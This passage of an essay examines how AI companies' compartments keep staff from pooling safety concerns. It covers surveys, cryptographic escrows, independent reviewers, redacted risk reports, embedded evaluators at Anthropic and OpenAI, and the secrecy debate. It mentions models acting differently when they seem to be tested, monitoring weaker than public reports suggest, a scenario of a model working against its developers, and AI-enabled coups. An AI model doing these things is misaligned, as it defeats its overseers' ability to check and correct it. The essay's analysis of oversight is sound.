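A thief would learn almost nothing from a survey like this. A question that named an unreleased model would reveal its existence to the whole company, but the question could refer to "any model due out this quarter" instead.

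Surveys don't help when evidence is split among employees, and they can make the problem worse. In the first version of the story about the four employees, each had a harmless explanation for what they saw. A survey would have found that hardly anyone wanted a delay, and the published result would have reassured all four.

There are precedents in government. For many years the United States surveyed federal employees and published the results by agency, including how many thought they could report a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. After the Columbia accident, NASA hired a consultancy to survey its staff and published the finding that they weren't fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. No AI company appears to have published what its staff think of a planned release.

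The main weakness of an anonymous survey is that its results can reveal individual answers. The federal survey produced no separate report for an office with fewer than ten respondents, but a minimum size isn't enough if groups overlap. Suppose a company publishes that 7 of the 12 people in a department want a delay, and that 6 of the department's 11 engineers do. The twelfth person is the manager, so everyone can work out that she wants a delay. Publishing only company-wide totals avoids this, but it also hides which project people are worried about.

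Employees may also not believe the promise. A survey that arrives through a personal link on a company laptop is easy to trace, even if human resources says otherwise. An outside firm could hold the answers, or the company could use randomized response, a technique the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one variant, each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails.

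If 1,000 employees do this and 400 say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the coins. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff are worried. But a manager who sees one person's yes can conclude only that there is a 56% chance this person is worried. The coins also make the results less precise, so the company-wide figure could be off by about six percentage points in either direction, and the method is useless for a team of ten.

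### Sealed reports that wait for a match

Some worried employees have more to say than yes or no, but don't want to be the first to say it. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic addressed this problem in a 2012 law review article, *Information Escrows*, with sexual harassment as a main example. A victim gives her accusation to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed unless somebody else accuses the same person. The intermediary then passes both accusations to the authorities.

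Callisto, a US nonprofit, began offering such a system to college students in 2015. A student could write a time-stamped account of an assault and either send it to the college at once or leave it with Callisto until another student named the same person.

That arrangement requires a lot of trust in whoever holds the accounts. In 2018 Anjana Rajan and colleagues published a cryptographic design for Callisto, under which its own staff can't read an entry until there is a match. In simplified form, it works like this:

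1. The victim enters something that identifies the accused uniquely, such as the address of a social media profile.
2. Her computer disguises the address and sends it to a server, which scrambles it with a secret key and returns it. The server never learns the address, but the same address always ends up as the same scrambled value.
3. Her computer uses that value to define a straight line, so everyone who names the same person gets the same line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the key that locks her contact details.
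4. She deposits the locked details, one point on the line, and a tag that will match the tag of anyone else who names this person.
5. Once a second victim deposits another point, the system can draw the line, find the key and pass both sets of details to a counsellor.

Suppose the line is y = 3x + 7 and the key is 7. The first victim deposits the point (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so the key can't be worked out from it alone. The second victim deposits (5, 22). Only one line passes through both points, and it crosses the y-axis at 7, which is the key. Real systems use enormous numbers. To require five reports instead of two, a designer would replace the line with a curve that takes five points to determine.

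In 2020, Venkat Arun and colleagues proposed another version that divides the escrow among several independent organizations, so that a minority of them can't open a report early. It also lets each person choose how many matching reports there must be before theirs opens.

No AI company has publicly said that it runs an escrow, so this example is invented. Twenty employees in different compartments have each seen a new model behave better when it seems to recognize a test. To file a sealed report, an employee picks a label from a fixed list, here "acts differently when tested", and describes what happened. Nobody sees the first four reports. When the fifth arrives, the program opens all five for a reviewer with access to every compartment and tells the five employees that their reports match. If each of the 20 has a 30% chance of filing, there is a 76% chance that at least five will.

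Most of the difficulty comes from labeling the concerns. A social media address identifies one person, but a worry about a model has no standard identifier, so people may label the same worry differently. If each person who files is equally likely to choose "acts differently when tested" or "test results unreliable", the chance that either label gets five reports falls to about 32%. More precise labels would help, but a label such as "trained on the test's own grader" would reveal to everyone who reads the list that some team probably did this. Broader labels reveal less, but they also match unrelated complaints.

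An escrow mostly helps people who already share a worry, because matching works badly when each person holds a different piece of the evidence. The tester's odd runs and the training engineer's choice of grader belong under different labels, and the engineer wouldn't have filed anything.

Five matching reports may also all come from one rumour or one faulty dashboard. That is a good reason to release them to a reviewer instead of raising an alarm. The reviewer can ask each person whether they saw the behaviour themselves, and on which machine.

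Small compartments are harder still. If only six people have seen a result and each has a 30% chance of filing a report, the chance that at least five will file is about 1%. Lowering the requirement from five reports to two raises the chance of meeting it to 58%, but a manager who learns that two of his six staff have complained can probably guess which two. He could also try to learn names by filing false reports until there were enough to open a real one. If the escrow accepts one report from each verified employee, he would need three accomplices to do this when five reports are required, and none when two are required.

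An escrow might lead some people who would have spoken up at once to seal a report instead and feel they had done their part. The company would then hear of the danger later, or never. To address this, sealed reports could expire after, say, two weeks, and the program could then ask the writer whether to send the report on its own, perhaps through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

### A reviewer with every clearance

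Someone has to read the reports once the escrow releases them. When the evidence is split across compartments, a reader with access to all of them matters more than the escrow. Conjecture's chief executive has that access, but he is hardly independent.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's nuclear plants, has used a more independent procedure for decades. An employee who disagrees with a decision or a technical position can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency appoints a small panel of people who took no part in the decision, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel studies the documents, interviews the employee and writes a report. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision in writing, and the employee can appeal. If the employee agrees, the agency can publish the file with sensitive material removed.

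Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal. In 2014, after the Associated Press reported on his objection, the NRC released the file. Anyone at the agency who shared his doubts could then read his argument and the panel's answer.

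An AI company could copy much of this procedure. It would give Ruth a right to a reasoned answer from people who have looked into her concern, which the law doesn't give her. But the panel would know who she is, and some NRC staff who used the procedure have said their careers suffered for it. The procedure also starts only once someone has formed an opinion, so it wouldn't have prompted the training engineer to mention his shortcut.

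A reviewer could look for connections between compartments without waiting for complaints. A company with 30 compartments has 435 pairs to compare, and the important connection may involve three or four compartments at once. AI tools could do a first pass, but both the reviewer and a tool that can search everything are attractive targets.

### Risk reports with the gaps filled in

A company could write down what it knows about its models' dangers and let the whole staff read it, instead of clearing one person for everything. This would help with both losses, because colleagues would have the same evidence and know that the others had it too.

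OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to share some safety information with staff, but neither has promised everyone the full report. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said its risk reports and decisions would be visible inside the company, with redactions where its compartments required them. Under the April 2025 version, employees could ask for a summary of test results. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to give ordinary staff summaries without the most sensitive information, and to show a fuller version to a smaller group who might notice technical problems.

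Anthropic has combined internal reviewers with outside ones. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company. Two other Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed the work. For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

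Redactions can change what a reader concludes. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

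METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers didn't have much faith in the safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

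The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An Anthropic engineer who relies on that monitoring but has read only the public version may therefore trust it too much. There is good reason to keep such examples from the public, because describing what a monitor misses helps anyone trying to evade it, including models if the text ends up in their training data. There is much less reason to keep them from an engineer who could fix the monitor.

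Jurkovic and colleagues did this work before METR had deeper access, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The larger limitation is that they could assess only what Anthropic had written down. Even a complete report leaves out what nobody has pieced together yet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary from a security point of view, mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's automated filters. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap at the time, so no earlier report could have warned staff about it.

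### METR's desks at Anthropic

An embedded assessor can look for what the report omits. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and likened the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants outsiders to see that material and publish their reasoning.

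Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

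The November assessment of research speed was an early test of these terms. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They accepted free use of the company's models but no payment.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

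That right is useful because readers learn that the public argument has gaps and roughly where they are, but they still can't check the argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. It would help if more employees read such evidence and disagreed about it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The company also published principles for them, one of which gives it time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations as evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but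 argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | What limits its publications |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers | Whether training encourages models to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
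| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise while a model is in training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

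Transluce staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each of them and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including those on internal models, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the compartments.

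The terms for talking to staff are stricter. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits on its work essential. One limit is a list of employees, approved in advance by OpenAI, whom Apollo's staff may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

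OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But an employee in Ruth's position still can't tell Apollo about her four odd runs privately, because OpenAI would know she had made contact before she had said anything useful. After the October dismissals, making that contact would take some courage.

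### Why staff may still feel alone

Suppose an embedded assessor does interview the tester and the training engineer from the story of the four employees. The tester tells him about the odd runs, the engineer tells him about the grader, and he immediately realizes that the model's perfect score means little. But he has promised both of them confidentiality, and he has promised the company not to carry training methods between compartments, so he can't tell the tester what he has learned. If the company redacts the evidence from his report, she will read that the score is unreliable without learning why, or whether anyone in training is worried. Halpern and Moses would say that he has discovered the fact but not published it.

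The same thing can happen with worry alone. An assessor who interviews 15 people in the company of 100 should meet about nine who want a delay. All nine may leave thinking their view is unusual. The assessor could correct this by reporting that nine of the 15 people interviewed want to wait, which would reveal nothing about the model.

Apollo may be unable to publish even that sentence. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. The rule makes sense for claims about models, because an employee may be mistaken about what another team did. It makes less sense for a count of opinions, since what people told the assessor is the evidence. The count would still need a caveat, because people on a management-approved list may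 not be typical.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. One of her reasons is that publishing creates common knowledge between companies. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Teams in separate compartments of the same company have a similar problem. A tester may not be allowed to read the training team's files, but she can read a public report and knows the training team can too. Cotra accepts that companies will insist on some redactions, but they may redact the evidence most worth discussing.

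| Arrangement | Which loss it repairs | What it can leak | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey with published results | Unshared worry | Almost no secrets, but possibly the views of people in small groups | US federal agencies, including NASA |
| Information escrow | Unshared worry | The existence of a project or method, through its labels | Callisto, on US campuses |
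| Panel or reviewer with every clearance | Split evidence | Potentially everything, if a spy recruits the reviewer | The NRC, for individual disputes |
| Full risk report for all staff | Both, for dangers the company has already recognized | Whatever the report contains | Only in part, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Embedded assessor | Split evidence | Little, if redactions work; more if someone compromises the assessor | Anthropic and OpenAI, since 2026 |

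These arrangements would work better together. An embedded assessor has access to several compartments and doesn't depend on the company's managers for a promotion, so employees might trust him with a survey or an escrow more than they would trust human resources. He could also pass one team's question to another without saying who had asked. To help the 60 worried employees, the company would have to let any of them contact him without its knowledge and let him publish a count of what they told him.

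## Is the security worth the loss of shared awareness?

A company with an embedded assessor may not need to tell everyone everything, but it still has to decide how many of its own people to inform. Two former OpenAI employees have made the best-known arguments about that choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, wants companies to share the details of their most valuable methods with only a few dozen vetted people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned the same year and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a company will end up trusting a dangerous AI by letting only a few dozen people judge whether it is safe.

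### The case for locking down

Aschenbrenner published his argument in June 2024 as part of *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay. He estimated that better methods were roughly tripling what the same computing power could achieve each year, so stealing the unpublished methods still to come might be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He thought GPT-4's weights were worth little without the methods used to train it, but that the weights of a model that could do AI research would be valuable because China could immediately use it to develop a successor.

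The point about weights looks stronger now than it did then. In August 2026 Anthropic privately estimated that AI had made its research nearly twice as fast. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can yet reliably keep out a determined government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that RAND placed both companies at or just below level 3 of its five security levels. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems when it made the assessments. But the company had conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards weren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks.

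Aschenbrenner then argues that the secrets can be protected, because probably only dozens of people at a company "need to know" the key details of any one breakthrough, and the company could vet, silo and closely monitor them. He may be right about how many people need the details to build a model. But different people need them to notice a fault, and nobody can list those people in advance, which was the September 11 commission's objection to need-to-know. Aschenbrenner does allow that more people may need the basic idea behind a method. Sharing that much would have been enough for the tester in the story of the four employees, who only needed to know which grader had been chosen.

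He illustrates the value of secrecy with a measurement from 1940. Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard and others persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check his own against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Some historians doubt that this mistake was decisive. But if secrecy did keep Bothe from finding his error, it can also keep a company's training engineer from finding his, because he can't check his work against a result that another team isn't allowed to show him.

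Some people object that strict security rules would slow American companies down. Aschenbrenner answers that keeping a lead while working at 90% speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. This assumes that the rules stop all theft and that without them thieves take everything. It also leaves out the warnings that staff never give because the rules keep them from comparing concerns. A company could protect its whole lead and still release a model with a fault that two of its teams could have found together.

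His best argument is that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure its AI was under control, whereas a country one or two months ahead could not. Harjas (2026) makes the same argument with newer evidence in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. In July 2026 a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas argues that a government could do far more, and that the theft of an AI researcher would leave American companies with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". He concludes that they shouldn't push the frontier at all until they can protect what they build.

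This is a good reason for people who fear AI to want tight security, but only if the leader would use its lead to be more cautious. The lead over China also isn't the only one that matters. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, so neither can pause for six months without expecting the other to pass it, however well it guards its weights. OpenAI's executives reportedly told two worried employees that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. A company under that pressure may use a longer lead to release more models.

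### The forecast two years on

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by about June 2026. There is no public proof that this happened, but a successful spy wouldn't leave any. The known insider cases don't settle the question, because Linwei Ding copied Google's files before Aschenbrenner made the prediction, and prosecutors link the engineer accused of recording OpenAI's meetings to Saudi Arabia.

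Other evidence suggests that the threat is real but takes more than one form. Former officials told a House committee in July that US agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Siloing staff does nothing to prevent distillation, which three US agencies warned in September was being used by Chinese companies against the leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

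Aschenbrenner also thought only a government project could protect the most advanced models from China. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, found that most of his technical forecasts had come true or were on track, but most of his political proposals had made no progress. The companies have instead been hiring from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025), and doesn't seem to have publicly revised his security forecast.

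AI companies are still under pressure to divide information into smaller compartments. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said better protection would mean restricting employees' access to sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require the companies to do more.

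### The case for telling more people

Kokotajlo made the opposite case in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that when a company first built an AI as good as the best humans at every mental task, it would keep this secret for months. Only the leaders, the security staff and a few teams would know. He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new ability, and thought they would wait longer as the stakes rose, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. Fewer people would also need to know, since AI would be doing much of the research.

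*AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several colleagues, depicts this at a fictional company. The only people who know the full abilities of the company's best model are a small group of researchers, executives and US officials, and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company. In one ending, the leaders press on despite evidence that a later model is working against them. In the other, they slow down and bring in outside researchers.

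So far, companies have been less secretive than Kokotajlo feared. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters they were worried about unreleased models, and Anthropic let METR's evaluators work inside the company. But these models may not yet be the kind he had in mind, and much of the detailed evidence is still secret.

His next premise is that such a small group will probably get it wrong. A few dozen people would check whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously, while everyone around them wanted to use the AI. He thought the most likely result was that the AI would have the wrong aims and its overseers would believe it was safe. He estimated that telling outsiders about the AI would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

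The record of earlier programmes supports the worry about small groups, but the multiplier is too high if it is taken as the increase in discoveries. The students in the hidden-profile experiments held all the facts between them but still mostly chose the wrong candidate. A thousand readers who all see the same summary may also make the same mistake.

Kokotajlo also doubts that secrecy would keep information from the people it is meant to exclude. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and he expects Beijing to learn what American companies are doing regardless of what the public knows. This is a strong argument against hiding a project's existence or dangers, but a weaker one against hiding its methods, because someone can know that a rival has a powerful model without knowing how to build one. American competitors, which presumably spy less than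 China does, might also learn a good deal from a more open company.

He used to oppose openness for a related reason. He thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to think they would race as hard as they could anyway, though he says he isn't confident about this. He proposes a compromise in which companies would keep their weights secret but publish what their best internal models could do and why they thought the public was safe. Employees could criticize that reasoning online without asking permission, and at least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models.

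Most of this would reveal little that a thief could use. The outside access is riskier, because ten thousand people querying an unreleased model would give rivals many more chances to distill it. Ajeya Cotra's narrower proposal, that assessors publish more of their evidence, would let more people check the companies' claims without letting anyone query the models.

### Power in a few hands

Kokotajlo also worries that if the AI works as intended, the few people who control it could use it to take power. He expects a company to tell the White House early, partly so that the president will regard any later whistleblower as a traitor.

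*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems could do much of the work of these people without refusing. If only a small group can use the strongest systems, nobody else has comparable help in resisting, and others may not know that they need to resist. The paper therefore recommends that companies share access to powerful AI among several independent parties, and tell more people what the systems can do and how the companies are using them.

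Staff can help with the second of these without access to the model. Suppose a security engineer learns that two executives are using an unreleased model to plan how to discredit a regulator. She can refuse to help and report them, even if she can't run the model herself. But if compartments keep her from learning about the plan, she can do neither. Her refusal will also matter less as AI takes over more of her job, so it would be better for her to find out early.

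Davidson and his colleagues also want strong security, because someone could steal a version of a model that lacks safeguards or tamper with a model so that it secretly served them. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights restrains executives as well as spies. Compartments usually don't restrain executives, because those at the top have access to every compartment. No AI company's leaders are publicly known to have attempted anything like a coup, so this argument rests on what future systems would make possible.

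### Fifty people or five hundred

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose each person a company briefs on a secret model has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking. If the model is dangerous, each also has a 1% chance per year of recognizing the danger and raising it. If everyone acts independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

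| People read in | At least one leak | At least one warning | At least five warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | Almost 0% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 5% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

Going from 50 people to 500 adds about 34 percentage points to the chance of a leak and 60 to the chance of a warning. But the warnings only matter if there is a danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one, and that any warning is enough to prevent the harm. Then 500 people are better than 50 as long as a leak would do less than about 17% as much damage as the danger. If the chance of a danger is only 2%, that threshold falls to about 3.5%.

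The best number of people to inform may be between 50 and 500. If the chance of danger is 10% and a leak would do a fifth as much damage as the danger itself, informing 50 people is slightly better than informing 500, but informing about 180 is better than either. The first 180 people provide most of the possible gain in warnings, while each extra person still adds to the risk of a leak.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 500 people work in 50 teams of ten, and each team notices or misses the danger together because its members read the same dashboard and trust the same lead, the chance of a warning falls back to 39%. The company has then accepted the extra leaks without making a warning more likely. The chance also falls to 39% if people in the larger group are a tenth as likely to speak up because each assumes that somebody else will.

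Someone also has to act on the warning. If the company does so only a quarter of the time, a group of 500 is the better choice only if a leak would do less than about 4% as much damage as the danger, instead of 17%. Several warnings may work better than one, since a manager who dismisses one may listen to five, but the company will almost never get five from a group of 50. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that technical staff, as well as leaders, should be able to start an emergency pause. That would make warnings harder to ignore, but mistaken ones would do more harm.

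### Staff who leak or are wrong

A company could object that the people most likely to raise an alarm are also the most likely to leak. Someone who believes their employer is risking everyone's lives has a strong reason to break a promise of secrecy. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His post had 170 million views by the time Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

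Coxon did a lot to raise the alarm, but the post contained no technical secrets, and a competitor would have gained more by hiring him. The Astra story is a better example of the risk, since the anonymous person who described the technique to The Information also described it to OpenAI's competitors. But neither Ding nor the engineer accused of recording OpenAI's meetings appears to have acted out of fear of AI. Shutting out worried employees would protect a company from some embarrassing news stories, but much less from people like Ding and the engineer. It might also encourage leaks to the press if staff had no other way to be heard.

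The possibility that worried staff are wrong is harder to dismiss. Suppose each person also has a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm. A company that reads in 50 people will get about one false alarm every two years, and one that reads in 500 will get about five a year. If managers spend weeks investigating each one and find nothing, they may start to ignore real warnings.

Expertise doesn't settle such disputes either. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but he also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Need-to-know rules also make false alarms harder to clear up. A company can limit the disruption from a false alarm by investigating before it delays anything.

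### Guarding the method and sharing the result

The calculation treats every leak as equally harmful. A company might get most of the warnings from staff and avoid most of the damage from leaks if it could share what staff need to compare their concerns while withholding the information a thief would want.

Suppose 50 people know a secret training method and another 450 see only the model's test results. Each of the 450 is a quarter as likely to recognize a danger as someone who knows the method. Sharing the results still raises the chance of at least one warning to about 80%, which is two thirds of the increase that would come from telling all 500 everything. The chance that someone leaks the method stays at 5%. The chance that one of the 450 leaks a test result is 36%, but most such leaks would embarrass the company more than they would help a rival.

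This works well for model weights, since staff can read test results without being able to copy the model, and it works even better for counts of worried employees. It fails when the result itself is dangerous, as with the cryptography findings.

It is hardest to apply when the secret method is what makes the model dangerous, as critics said of Astra. The Information's report alarmed outside researchers because of how OpenAI had built the model. Hashim reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Before September, he could have read good test scores without knowing there was anything to worry about.

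Even so, OpenAI could have shared part of the answer without revealing how it built Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A company can measure this by getting a model to misbehave in a test and checking how often someone reading its written reasoning notices, and it can share that figure with all its staff. Pachocki later gave a figure for the depth of Astra's computation, which was also part of the answer.

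Neither figure fully replaces knowing the method. A tester who doesn't know the method may not think to test for its effects, and a good score shows only that readers caught the misbehaviour someone thought to try. If the score drops sharply from one model to the next, colleagues will want to know why, and the reason may be the secret method. As with Astra, rivals can also benefit just from learning that a leading company uses a technique.

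In such cases someone outside the training team has to see the method, but the whole staff doesn't need to. Suppose the company adds ten experienced testers to the original 50 people, and each tester has a 10% chance of recognizing the danger after seeing the method. The chance of a leak rises from 4.9% to 5.8%, and the chance of a warning from 39% to 79%. That is almost as good as showing test results to 450 more people, provided the ten don't all share a blind spot. The other employees would still have to rely on the testers' judgment, so the company would need to let the ten tell all staff whether they thought the release should wait.
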